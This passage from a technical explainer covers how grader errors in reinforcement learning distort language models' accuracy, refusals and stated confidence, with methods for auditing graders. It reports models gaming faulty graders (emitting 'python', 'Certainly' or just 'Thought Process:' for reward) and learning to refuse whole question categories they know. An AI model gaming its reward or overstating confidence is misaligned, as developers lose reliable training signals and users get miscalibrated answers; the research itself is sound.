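"To the result" and "reason step by" were almost equally common before training, so the two graders would have had similar false acceptance rates. The run with "to the result" ended at 68 per cent accuracy, but the run with "reason step by" ended at 2 per cent because that phrase came from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse replies, but it was rarer, and the model stopped using it before it could do any harm.

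A grader that makes fewer errors at the start of training can still produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues tested graders that accepted near misses only above the right number, or only below it. These graders made fewer false acceptances at the start than one that accepted both, but the models' accuracy ended lower, especially for OLMo, probably because the graders rewarded a consistent over- or underestimate.

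The effect also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the grader that ruined the other two models didn't harm it. However, when the grader accepted near misses, its accuracy collapsed at almost every tolerance, while the other models' accuracy only levelled off.

The designed errors are more regular than those of most real graders, but models can exploit real graders too. Egashira and colleagues cite a study in which language-model graders were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers but gave worse results in training, because the trained models learned to produce wrong answers that the language-model graders accepted.

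### What the accuracy results imply for confidence

Egashira and colleagues measured only accuracy, and their models did not state a confidence. If a confidence reward leads the model to the same kinds of answer, the likely effect on confidence follows from the formula for g. The experiment did not test this condition, but it is plausible because an answer with a higher g earns more under both rewards.

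If the grader accepts nearly everything the model writes, g is close to 1 and the model does best to state 100 per cent confidence every time. OLMo trained on near misses would then overstate its accuracy by 46 percentage points and have an AUROC of 0.5. But the same model would have nearly the maximum reward and an ECE close to zero when measured against the grader's verdicts.

When the grader accepts or rejects every reply in a group, an accuracy reward stops changing the model, but a confidence reward would still change it. If the grader accepts every reply, the RLCR reward is 1 − (1 − q)², where q is the stated confidence, so training continues to raise q.

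Reinforcement learning should give better confidence than supervised training on a fixed set when the model can avoid the false rejections. As the model stops using the forms that the grader rejects, r falls and g moves closer to p. But if the grader rejects every answer on some subject, rewording doesn't help, and the best confidence on that subject is zero however much the model knows.

Egashira and colleagues also used the exact checker on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten restored most of the accuracy lost to near misses or "Certainly". For "python", one step in ten was not enough, but one in two prevented the collapse. In most cases, though, the faulty grader still accepted almost everything by the end, because the models kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct work.

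This remedy would therefore do much less for confidence than for the choice of answer. If the faulty grader accepts every answer on nine steps and the exact checker grades the tenth, the best confidence is 0.9 + 0.1p, where p is the answer's chance of being right. When p is 0.5, that gives 0.95. The exact verdicts can guide the choice of answer because only they distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the stated confidence averages over all the verdicts.

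### When the grader can see the model's doubts

A model trained to express confidence may write "I'm not sure, but" before its answer, list possible errors, or state its confidence as a number. If the grader sees this text, it can grade the same answer differently.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) measured this effect for verbal hedges. The researchers took 2,000 human-graded answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing to trivia questions and search queries. They used GPT-4o to add phrases of doubt or certainty, and people checked the results. Five language-model judges then graded each version against the reference answer. The table gives the judges' error rates on GPT-4's answers, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

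| Judge | r, plain answer | r, hedged answer | a, plain answer | a, hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0% | 52.2% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.2% | 8.2% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.4% | 22.6% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.5% | 11.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 26.3% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Four of the five judges accepted fewer answers, both correct and incorrect, when the answers were hedged. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more, but its false acceptances changed by only about five answers. The effect also varied with the source of the answers. Hedging raised GPT-4o's false rejection rate by 6.6 percentage points on New Bing's answers, instead of 19.

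Confident or hedged wording barely affected human graders. Nine annotators graded 100 questions, three per version, and their accuracy was 87.3 per cent for plain answers, 87.3 for confident ones and 87.0 for hedged ones. Some hedges made the answer ambiguous, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a strict judge could treat as a refusal. The judges tested are also old by now, and newer ones may react less. A developer can repeat the test on a current judge by adding hedges to a few hundred answers and comparing the verdicts.

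A grader with GPT-4o's error rates accepts an answer at p = 0.60 with probability 0.63 if the answer is plain and 0.49 if it is hedged. Hedging lowers the answer's best RLCR reward from 0.39 to 0.24, so training would teach the model to stop hedging in words, whether or not the doubt was justified.

A visible number could cause a further problem. A proper scoring rule gives the right incentive only if the stated probability doesn't influence the outcome. Suppose a judge accepts a certain answer 40 per cent of the time when the model states zero confidence, rising steadily to 60 per cent when it states full confidence. The acceptance probability is then 0.40 + 0.20q, and the expected RLCR reward is

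2q(0.40 + 0.20q) − q² = 0.80q − 0.60q².

This is highest at q = 0.67, where the judge accepts the answer only 53 per cent of the time, so the model would be overconfident even by the judge's own verdicts. These numbers are invented, and the 2024 study tested only verbal hedges, but any judge that favours confident replies would push the model towards overconfidence.

### Grading only the extracted answer

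The remedy is to separate the answer from the rest of the reply before grading. Damani and colleagues' models put the reasoning, the answer, the analysis of possible errors and the confidence in separately marked parts of the reply. In testing, they give their judge the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, but withhold the reasoning because it could bias the judge. Luo and colleagues use a parser to separate the answer from the confidence, and compare only the answer with the reference.

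Other training set-ups are less clear about whether the judge sees the model's reasoning. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reasoning model on 10,000 factual questions, with a language-model judge's verdict as the reward. The paper's pseudocode gives the judge the question, the reference answer and the response, and has no step that removes the reasoning. After training, the model tends to propose an answer and then reconsider it, sometimes several times. A judge that saw this reasoning might accept a wrong final answer because the right one appeared earlier.

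A judge that has a reference answer can grade almost as accurately when the reasoning is hidden. Without a reference, the judge may need to see the steps to check a calculation. In that case, a developer can remove the confidence statement and the discussion of possible errors but keep the steps, although their wording can still influence the verdict.

Extraction also makes the correctness label depend on what the model puts in the answer field. Damani and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems with numerical answers. On other kinds of question, it often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the field. Its accuracy on other subjects rose from 43.8 to 49.8 per cent when the prompt warned against this. A developer should therefore read some replies in which the reasoning and the extracted answer disagree.

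The answer field can also contain a hedge, such as "probably Richard Rodgers". The prompt should ask for the answer alone, and the clean-up rules can remove common hedging phrases before grading. When several replies to a question contain the same extracted answer, the program can grade it once and reuse the verdict. This saves calls to the judge and gives those replies the same label, whatever confidence they state.

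## Which grader errors carry over to new questions

Most questions people ask a model were not in its training, so a grader's mistake does the most damage when it changes the model's confidence on other questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 reinforcement-learning runs to test which mistakes do this. The effect of wrongly accepting a single answer was mostly limited to that question. But when the grader rejected right answers to one kind of question, the model stopped answering new questions of that kind, even though it still had the knowledge to answer them.

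### The models, the graders and the cuts

Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and an abstention 0.5. Each run used 750 training questions from TriviaQA, NQ-open or PopQA, whose questions ask for one fact about a named person, place or work. They tested the models on about 750 other questions from the same set. Training lasted 120 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight sampled answers per question, so each question came up about five times. A KL penalty kept the models close to their starting point.

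The graders included string matching and five judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters that graded without a reference answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, also graded without one. In some runs, one of the small judges, Qwen3.5-9B, was given the reference answer. Yue and Vance also built graders with mistakes they placed by hand, to test causes.

Each small judge returns a probability that the answer is correct. With a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5 judge accepted 70 to 80 per cent of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained with it answered nearly every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 50 or 35 per cent of the untrained model's answers. They also used a threshold, called the key-matched cut, at which a judge accepted as many answers as string matching did.

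A strict cut forces a grader to reject right answers. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the grader accepts only a share A of all answers, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the right ones. On PopQA, 83 per cent of Llama's answers were right, so a grader that accepts 35 per cent of them rejects at least 58 per cent of the right answers, however accurate its scores are. At this cut, the Qwen3.5 judge accepted only answers that it scored above 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

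An answer counts as right in the audited truth if either string matching or Claude Sonnet 5.5, when shown the reference, accepts it. Human annotators agreed with Sonnet's audit on 93 per cent of the 189 items they could settle. Sonnet is also one of the graders, so its audit might favour the models trained on its labels. Yue and Vance therefore repeated the main comparisons with string matching alone as the truth, and the differences between graders had the same direction.

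### Accepted wrong answers stay on their own questions

A model tends to repeat a wrong answer that the judge used to train it has accepted. On training questions, that judge accepted the model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than the other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9 per cent of the effect carried over.

A cleaner test used a grader whose errors followed no pattern. The grader computed a hash, an arbitrary but repeatable number, from each question and answer, and accepted a wrong answer if the number fell in a fixed 35 per cent of the range. After the models were trained, the grader accepted 83 to 85 per cent of their wrong answers to training questions. On new questions it accepted 35 to 36 per cent, the rate expected by chance.

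The models memorised these answers through repetition. The second time a question came up, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose by 12 points, and by the fifth time it had risen by 24 to 28. Adding 100 training steps without more repetition raised it by at most 3 points. A developer with enough questions can therefore avoid much of this memorisation by using each question once.

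Gupta and Joshi list a similar result for programming. Unit tests that let some wrong programs pass raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20.

A lenient judge still does harm on new questions, because the model learns how often the judge accepts answers. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new PopQA questions after training with the Qwen3.5 judge at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 11 after training with string matching.

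The models also learned little about individual new questions from the graders' correct verdicts. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with a simple rule applied to the untrained model. The rule samples 32 answers to every question and abstains on the questions where the fewest samples agree, abstaining as often as the trained model does. They scored both by the true reward, which is the training reward recomputed with the audited truth on a scale from 0 to 100. Models trained with string matching scored 0.8 points below the rule on average. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it and those trained with the reference-shown judge scored 1.0 above, but neither of these two differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

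A grader with access to the correct answers improved only about one more answer in a hundred than a grader without it. On a new question, the trained model has no grader, so it can use only its own uncertainty and what it has learned about questions or answers of that type.

### Twelve verdicts and the capitals of former states

Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 were about the capital of a former state, such as an abolished empire. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the Qwen3.5 judge at its 35 per cent cut rejected 11 of those answers. Yue and Vance then tested the trained models on the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama answered correctly for 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it refused to answer 98 per cent of the former-state questions it had previously got right, compared with 1 per cent of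 the present-day ones.

The table shows how this loss grew as the same judge became stricter. The last column gives the loss in models trained with string matching plus random rejections, chosen because they abstained about as often.

| Judge's threshold | False rejection rate r | False acceptance rate a | Rejected of the twelve | New questions refused | Former-state capitals refused | The same with random rejections |
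|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (default) | 0.13 | 0.49 | 2 | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| 0.80 (key-matched) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 6 | 26% | 42% | 5% |
| 0.94 (50% cut) | 0.42 | 0.06 | 8 | 48% | 88% | 33% |
| 0.98 (35% cut) | 0.56 | 0.02 | 11 | 61% | 98% | 54% |

At the strictest cut, Llama refused most questions, so more than half of the loss would have occurred even with random rejections. The key-matched cut gives clearer evidence of the judge's effect, because Llama lost only 5 per cent of the capitals there with random rejections. With the judge's rejections, however, the loss at that cut ranged from 10 to 68 per cent across five runs.

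Other judges had the same effect. With four judges at the 35 per cent cut, Llama refused 89 to 98 per cent of the questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly, and Qwen refused 53 to 82 per cent.

The models could still give the right capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" during generation, Llama correctly named 94 per cent of the capitals it had refused to give. The judge had no general gap in its knowledge either, since in a separate test on TriviaQA, the Qwen3.5 judge could correctly answer 67 to 81 per cent of the questions on which it had rejected a right answer.

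#### Setting the verdicts by hand

To show that the twelve verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied the Qwen3.5 judge's rejections at the key-matched cut, with no judge running during training. They changed only its verdicts on the twelve answers. Llama refused 5 per cent of the new questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90 per cent when it rejected them all. Each of the three runs with the twelve rejections lost more than any of the three runs without them.

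In both versions, Llama refused only 6 to 8 per cent of new questions overall. Someone monitoring accuracy and the abstention rate would have had little reason to suspect that one model was refusing most questions in a category. The next section explains how to find such a category by counting rejections by kind.

A stricter grader, copied from the Mistral judge's 35 per cent cut, shows how the loss depends on the number of rejections.

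| Rejected of the twelve | Llama: capitals refused | Qwen: capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Training included about 490 verdicts on these twelve questions, because each question came up about five times with eight sampled answers each time. Supervised training on one stored answer per question would include only twelve.

#### Going further than the judge

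A trained model can refuse answers that its own judge would accept. At the 35 per cent cut, Llama refused 62 to 95 per cent of the former-state capitals that the judge accepted. With present-day states, it gave answers that the judge rejected. For example, the OLMo judge rejected 46 per cent of Llama's right answers about present-day states, but the Llama models trained with it refused only 5 per cent. For former states, the judge rejected 84 per cent of the right answers and the models refused 89 per cent.

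The reward explains most of this. If a model can recognise a former state but can't tell which individual capitals the judge would accept, it earns the most reward on average by refusing a kind of question when the judge accepts fewer than half of the answers, and answering otherwise. The OLMo judge accepted less than half for former states (16 per cent) and more than half for present-day ones (54 per cent). Qwen followed this pattern less closely. In seven of eight comparisons at the two stricter cuts, it refused a smaller share of the former-state capitals than its judge rejected.

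#### Other categories and a jury of judges

Yue and Vance wrote the list of capitals after seeing judges reject such answers, so they also used 2,569 fresh PopQA questions to test a second category, questions of the form "In what country is X?". The judges had often rejected answers to such questions in training. The table covers only questions that the untrained model answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 samples.

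| Grader in training | Llama: country questions refused | Qwen: country questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Judges at the 35% cut | 83% | 52% |
| Random rejections, equally strict | 42% | 27% |
| String matching | 3% | 4% |

At Llama's key-matched cut, models trained with the judges refused no more of these questions than models trained with random rejections. Both categories come from PopQA, but the general pattern appeared in all three question sets. At the 35 per cent cut, Yue and Vance compared pairs of judges on right answers that only one judge in the pair rejected. In 43 of 44 pairs, the models trained with the judge that rejected those answers refused them more often.

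A majority vote of five judges did not help. At the same strictness, the jury rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the models trained on its labels refused 85 per cent (Qwen) and 95 per cent (Llama) of the former-state capitals. The judges made the same mistakes. When one of four judges rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88 per cent of cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

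The jury graded individual answers better than its members did, with an AUROC of 0.96 for Qwen's answers against 0.90 to 0.94 for single judges. A developer could therefore loosen the jury's cut. If the jury had accepted only as many wrong answers as single judges did at their 50 per cent cut, it would have rejected two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance did not train with that looser cut.

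Models trained with a better-informed grader, either Sonnet or the reference-shown judge at its default threshold, refused none of the capitals they had known. But when Yue and Vance tightened the judge's threshold until it accepted only 35 per cent of answers, Llama again refused far more former-state capitals than present-day ones. A good reference therefore doesn't protect the model if the threshold makes the judge reject most right answers.

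### When string matching teaches general refusal

Wrong rejections by string matching carry over to new questions in the same way. On NQ-open, string matching rejected 37 to 39 per cent of the answers that the audit counted as right, compared with 4 to 13 per cent on the other two question sets. These rejections affected all kinds of questions, so the models learned to abstain in general. Llama abstained on 70 per cent of new questions, and its true reward was 59.8, down from 61.1 before training. In four of six Qwen runs, the model ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

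This follows from the formula for the acceptance probability. With r = 0.38 and almost no false acceptances, answering beats abstaining only when the answer's probability of being true is above 0.5/0.62, or 0.81. Qwen was right on only about half of these questions, so a model that can't tell which of its answers clear that threshold does best to abstain on every question.

Even when Yue and Vance blocked refusals, the four collapsed Qwen models were right on only 4 per cent of new questions, against 26 per cent for the untrained model. Knowledge of the refused capitals remained intact, but a model may not keep its knowledge when training goes this far.

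### Answer form also spreads

A model can give the same form of answer to any question, so a grader's preference for one form easily carries over to new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted most wrong answers of five words or more. Long answers became more common on new questions in all eight runs.

The OLMo judge produced a similar change without any such rule. Llama began to answer NQ-open questions in full sentences, with answers about twice as long as before, and it correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong. Most of the corrected answers that Yue and Vance read were real improvements, but a few were lenient calls in the audit.

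Other grader preferences about the form of an answer are harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge tended to accept replies that began with a phrase announcing reasoning. By the end of the run, 94 per cent of the model's outputs were only the words "Thought Process:".

### Memorised errors and learned patterns

Training can fit a wrong label either by memorising the label for that one question or by changing how the model responds to some feature of the question. Only the second affects new questions. Yue and Vance connect their results to older work on label noise, which found that neural networks learn patterns first and can memorise random labels individually.

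Dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions puts the errors on one scale. A ratio of 0 means the error affects only the training questions, and 1 means its effect carries over in full.

| Grader's error | Share that carries over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by a hash | 0.01 |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of every question type | 0.04 |
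| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Rejects the right answers that a particular strict judge rejects | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepts wrong answers that every judge accepts | 0.26 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects most right answers on eight visible question types | 0.77–0.87 |

Whether a grader error carries over to new questions depends more on whether the model can recognise when the error will happen than on whether it is a false rejection or a false acceptance. A direct test did not support Yue and Vance's expectation that false rejections would carry over more. False rejections still tend to be easier to recognise from the question. Judges' scores for different right answers to the same question were more alike (intraclass correlation 0.61) than their scores for different wrong answers (0.36).

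A pattern of grader errors can spread to new questions even when models see each training question only once. In a test on TriviaQA, the judge's rejections had about as large an effect on new questions when the models saw 3,840 questions once as when they saw 750 questions five times. Using each question once therefore reduces memorised mistakes but doesn't prevent the loss of a category.

These results seem to conflict with those of Egashira and colleagues, who found that systematic false rejections mostly delayed accuracy training. In their experiment, the rejections depended on the format or language of the answer, which the model could change. A model cannot change the topic of a question, for example from the Ottoman Empire to Kazakhstan. The rewards also differ. Under their accuracy reward, the model learns nothing from a group of replies that are all rejected, whereas a reward for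 abstention or confidence still favours refusing or stating lower confidence.

#### Two graders with the same error rate

How a grader's errors are spread across questions can change the damage by a factor of ten. Suppose every answer has a 0.9 probability of being right, and two graders each reject 10 per cent of right answers. The first rejects right answers at random, so the confidence that best fits its labels is 0.81 for every answer. The second rejects every answer to one recognisable kind of question, which makes up a tenth of the total, so the best-fitting confidence is 0 for that kind and 0.9 for the rest. The average confidence is 0.81 with both graders, but the average squared distance from the true probability is 0.0081 with the first and 0.081 with the second.

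Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for models that learn linearly and minimise squared error. They divide the errors in the training labels into a part that the model can reproduce from its features and a part that it can't. In their main case, only the first part carries over to the trained model, and it does so in full. In one of their examples, two sets of labels both have an average squared error of 5, but the trained model's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

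The theorem covers a simple classifier trained with the Brier score on a language model's frozen activations, which is one way to train confidence. It does not cover training that changes the whole model.

### How much confidence can rest on the question alone

Low confidence in a whole category can look like ordinary calibration, because some subjects are harder. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues tested how much a trained confidence estimate depends on recognising the question. They kept the questions and the correctness labels but replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong answer options. A classifier trained on this data could learn which questions the model tended to get right, but could not learn to check an answer against its question.

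This classifier still did about as well as one that was trained on the original answers but used only the language model's frozen activations as input. It did clearly worse than the same kind of classifier trained on the original answers. The best estimates therefore depend on both the question and the answer, but the question alone accounts for a good part of their performance.

Kapoor and colleagues compare the shortcut to judging a friend's fluency in several languages from a record of how often she makes mistakes in each. Someone who recognises which language she is speaking can guess how likely she is to be wrong without understanding a word. If the person who kept the record marked one language too harshly, the guess will underestimate her fluency in that language, and no one could tell this from the record alone.

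The same ambiguity affects labels from a judge. If a judge rejects many correct anatomy answers, the training data look the same as if the model were weak at anatomy. A classifier that relies on the question will assign low confidence to anatomy answers in either case.

### From abstention to a stated number

An abstention is a one-bit confidence report. Under Yue and Vance's reward, "I don't know" means that the model expects the grader to accept its answer less than half of the time. Extending their results to numerical confidence is an inference, and a search found no direct test of it.

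We can expect the same spread because both rewards depend on the acceptance probability g. If a grader mostly rejects right answers about former states, stating low confidence on those questions gets a higher reward, as abstaining does.

The closest evidence comes from simple classifiers that Yue and Vance trained on the untrained models' internal activations. A classifier fitted to a judge's verdicts on the training questions is itself a supervised estimate of g. On new questions, it predicted the trained model's refusals with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for a classifier fitted without the judge's verdicts. The improvement is small, but it appeared in all 35 combinations of judge, model and question set, so some of each judge's pattern carried over to new questions. Yue and Vance did not test whether the classifiers' probabilities were calibrated.

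A stated confidence should exaggerate a large bias less than an abstention does, because no threshold turns partial doubt into total refusal. At its 35 per cent cut, the Qwen3.5 judge accepted 13 per cent of Llama's right answers about former states and 86 per cent of those about present-day ones. A model that learned these rates would state confidences of 0.13 and 0.86, both too low for answers it almost always gets right. The 0.86 would also reflect the judge's strictness about present-day states, which the refusals largely concealed.

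Numeric confidence should also show small biases that don't change whether a model abstains. With its default threshold, the same judge rejected two of the twelve training answers, but Llama still didn't refuse any questions about former-state capitals. A model reporting a number could have lowered its confidence on those questions to about 0.83.

Gupta and Joshi cite another example, a reference-free grader that rejected 49.0 per cent of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent of those to the easiest quarter. A model trained on its labels that can recognise difficulty could roughly halve its confidence in right answers to hard problems without abstaining on the easier ones.

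Developers who train numerical confidence can leave the judge at a moderate threshold, because the model doesn't need a strict judge to learn to refuse. For Llama, the default threshold avoided the lost category but accepted 49 per cent of wrong answers, so the best-scoring confidence would be 0.49 even for an answer certain to be wrong. A later correction can fix a shift like this more easily than one that differs by category.

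### When models do better than their labels

A trained model doesn't always learn the errors in its labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can make better predictions than this weaker supervisor. In their main experiments, the strongest models copied their supervisor's mistakes less than smaller models did.

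Burns and colleagues attribute part of this to how easily the strong model can imitate the errors. In a synthetic test, they compared random errors, which a model can't predict, with errors from a weak model that used some of the strong model's own features. They conclude that the structure of the errors matters greatly, as well as their number. The judges' rejections of former-state capitals follow a pattern that is easy to imitate, so weak-to-strong generalization gives little reason to expect a stronger model to ignore them.

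A model's internal activations can also contain better information than its output shows. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on pairs of answers in which the more polished answer was worse. The judges' verdicts matched human labels 45.6 per cent of the time, while small classifiers trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6 per cent. With the influence of answer length and other surface features removed, the classifiers still reached 68.6 per cent.

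This shows that a judge's activations can contain useful information even when its verdict is wrong, much as Llama retained the capitals it refused to name. But the classifiers needed human labels, and they gave no advantage on two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time. Correctness graders usually score answers that way, so a developer can't assume that reading a judge's activations will correct its labels.

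#### Using the model's own agreement as the grader

Yue and Vance also replaced the grader with the untrained model's majority vote. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the reference. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This method needs no judge or correctness labels, and it took 24,000 short samples for each set of training questions.

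Across the six combinations of model and question set, the vote's true reward averaged 0.2 points below that of string matching, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. None of its 18 runs collapsed into refusing every question. Qwen refused to name 9 per cent of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused 11 per cent. On average, Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher than the vote, and the judge shown the reference answer scored 3.1 points higher, so better labels still helped somewhat.

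The vote failed for Qwen on TriviaQA, where it scored 3.4 points below string matching. Qwen was so overconfident there that 29 of its 32 samples had to agree before its most common answer was right half of the time. In the other five combinations of model and dataset, between 8 and 23 had to agree. The vote required only 20 to agree, so it rewarded many answers that were more often wrong than right, and Qwen learned to answer nearly every question.

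Raising the requirement to 27 removed the loss, but finding the right value takes labelled questions. Estimates from random sets of 100 labelled questions ranged from 15 to 31. The vote avoids the judge's biases, but it can't correct a misconception that the model repeats in most of its samples.

Agreement among sampled answers can also supply targets for numerical confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt at this with Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The planned version trained only on questions whose most common answer was correct, and it failed because nearly all of its targets were high. A version without this filter reached an AUROC of 0.77 on new TriviaQA questions. However, its targets appear to count the samples that were correct rather than those that agreed, so the result does not show that confidence can be trained without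 correctness labels.

### When to expect each outcome

A grader error is likely to carry over to new questions if the model can recognise the questions or answers it affects and the grader makes it often enough. When Yue and Vance had a grader reject 80 per cent of the right answers to one type of question, refusals of new questions of that type rose by 39 points, but they rose by only 10 points when the grader rejected 50 per cent. If nothing in the question or the form of the answer indicates when an error will happen, the error is likely to affect only the training questions, except that its average rate still shifts the model's confidence on all questions.

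*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes real annotation noise as often systematic and ambiguous, and argues that it is harder to remove than faults in the checking program.

The strength of the effect also depends on the training. Yue and Vance found a weaker form of the same pattern in smaller models. Their conclusion that the models' knowledge stays intact depends on the KL penalty. Without it, 22 to 94 per cent of the answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell from 75 to 39 per cent in two Llama runs with a lenient judge. They tested only short factual answers, so it is unknown whether the same losses occur in longer text.

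The table applies these results to the grader biases described so far. No study in the table measured the shift in numerical confidence, so the last column gives the closest effect that researchers have shown in a trained model.

| Grader bias | Label error | Expected shift in confidence | Shown in a trained model, or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts isolated wrong answers | Scattered false acceptances | Too high on repeated training questions; slightly too high elsewhere | Memorised answers and too few abstentions shown by Yue and Vance; number inferred |
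| Rejects right answers of all kinds | Scattered false rejections | Too low on all questions, most of all for right answers | General refusal shown by Yue and Vance; number inferred |
| Rejects one kind of question | Concentrated false rejections | Too low across that kind, including new questions | Refusal of the category shown by Yue and Vance; number inferred |
| Rejects a format that the model can change | False rejections by form | Small once the model changes format; too low if it can't | Change of format shown by Egashira and colleagues; confidence inferred |
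| Accepts long wrong answers | False acceptances by form | Too high for long answers | Spread of long answers shown by Yue and Vance; confidence inferred |
| Accepts near misses | False acceptances close to the right answer | Close to 1 for almost every answer | Lower accuracy shown by Egashira and colleagues; confidence inferred |
| Shares the model's misconceptions | False acceptances of the model's usual mistakes | Too high where the model most needs to express doubt | Partial carry-over of wrong answers that all judges accept shown by Yue and Vance; confidence inferred |
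| Uses outdated references | False rejections of current facts | Too low for up-to-date answers | Inferred only |
| Rejects hedged answers | False rejections of cautious wording | Fewer hedges in words, whether or not doubt is justified | Inferred only, from tests of judges |

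## Measuring a grader's errors and correcting for them

A developer who knows a grader's false acceptance rate a and false rejection rate r can predict how training will shift the model's confidence, and can undo part of the shift. Both rates depend on which model's answers are graded and on the questions, so rates measured on another model or another set of questions are only a rough guide. The developer has to measure them on the model about to be trained.

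### Auditing the grader

The audit starts with the untrained model. The developer samples the model's answers to the training questions using the training prompt, runs the grader on all of them, and saves both its score and its verdict for each answer. The developer also records crashes under a separate code from rejections, because a grader that crashes on a correct answer needs a different fix from one that rejects it.

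People or a stronger model then use the reference to judge whether each answer in a random sample of these is correct, without seeing the grader's verdict. Their judgments are the audited truth, though some are wrong. People who rechecked part of Yue and Vance's model-based audit agreed with 93 per cent of the decisions they checked. An audit that is wrong about 7 per cent of answers can detect an r of 0.35 but can't distinguish an r of 0.03 from one of 0.08.

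The developer then calculates r from the audited right answers and a from the audited wrong ones. With n right answers, the 95 per cent margin of error for r is

1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n).

Estimating an r of 0.35 to within 5 percentage points takes about 350 right answers. If the model is right 60 per cent of the time, the developer has to audit about 580 answers to find that many. The other 230 or so are wrong, which is enough to estimate an a of 0.05 to within 3 points.

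These margins assume that the errors are independent, which is not true when the sample contains several answers to the same question. With the correlation of 0.53 that Gupta and Joshi cite for eight answers to one question, the eight provide about as much information as 1.7 independent answers. Auditing one answer to each of 580 questions is therefore better than auditing eight answers to each of 73.

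Auditing an answer takes more work than grading it, so a developer may prefer to audit fixed numbers of accepted and rejected answers. The developer must then weight the results by how many answers the grader accepted and rejected. Suppose the grader accepts 5,300 of 10,000 answers, and the developer audits 200 accepted and 200 rejected ones. Of the accepted answers 4 are wrong, and of the rejected answers 119 are right. Scaling these up to all 10,000 answers gives 106 false acceptances and about 2,800 false rejections, out of roughly 2,000 wrong answers and 8,000 right ones. So r, the share of right answers rejected, is 0.35, and a, the share of wrong answers accepted, is 0.05. Taking r directly from the rejected sample would have given 119/200, or 0.60. The estimate of a is imprecise because it depends on only four answers, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.12.

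#### Breaking the rates down

The overall rates only predict the average shift. To find out whether the grader will also distort the ranking, the developer has to calculate r and a separately for each kind of question and each form of answer. Some question sets come with categories. For others, the developer can group questions by their first words or have a language model sort them. Grouping answers by length and by whether they contain numbers, dates, lists or units is enough to start with.

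For mathematics, Xin's rewriting test gives rejection rates for each form of answer without needing audited answers. Math-verify's default setting rejected 37.5 per cent of the harmless rewrites of sets (95 per cent interval 33.9 to 41.4) and none of the 2,062 unreduced fractions. DeepSeek-Math's string clean-up rejected 35.1 per cent of the rewritten square roots, compared with 0.2 per cent for math-verify. A developer can roughly estimate r by weighting each form's rejection rate by how often the model uses that form.

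Estimating r for each category with a margin of 5 points would take 350 right answers per category. A margin of 10 points would take 88 and is usually precise enough to decide whether a category needs attention.

Finally, the developer breaks the error rates down by the model's own certainty. To measure that certainty, the developer samples each question several times, 32 for example, and groups the answers by how many of the samples agree.

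#### Right answers that the model gives every time

When the model gives the same correct answer in nearly every sample, the grader's rejections of that answer are worth counting separately, by kind. False rejections distort confidence most where p is close to 1. Rejecting such a consistent answer also leaves the training algorithm with no accepted alternative, so a confidence reward pushes the stated confidence towards zero.

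This count would have exposed the former-state capitals that Llama learned to refuse in Yue and Vance's experiments. At the strictest cut, the judge rejected 11 of the 12 right answers of that kind, which is very unlikely to be chance. The count is less clear at the milder key-matched cut, although Llama still lost 42 per cent of the capitals there. The judge's overall r was 0.26, so we would expect about 3 rejections out of 12, and it made 6. If its errors were independent, it would make 6 or more about 6 per cent of the time, so several categories in a list of 100 would look that bad by chance.

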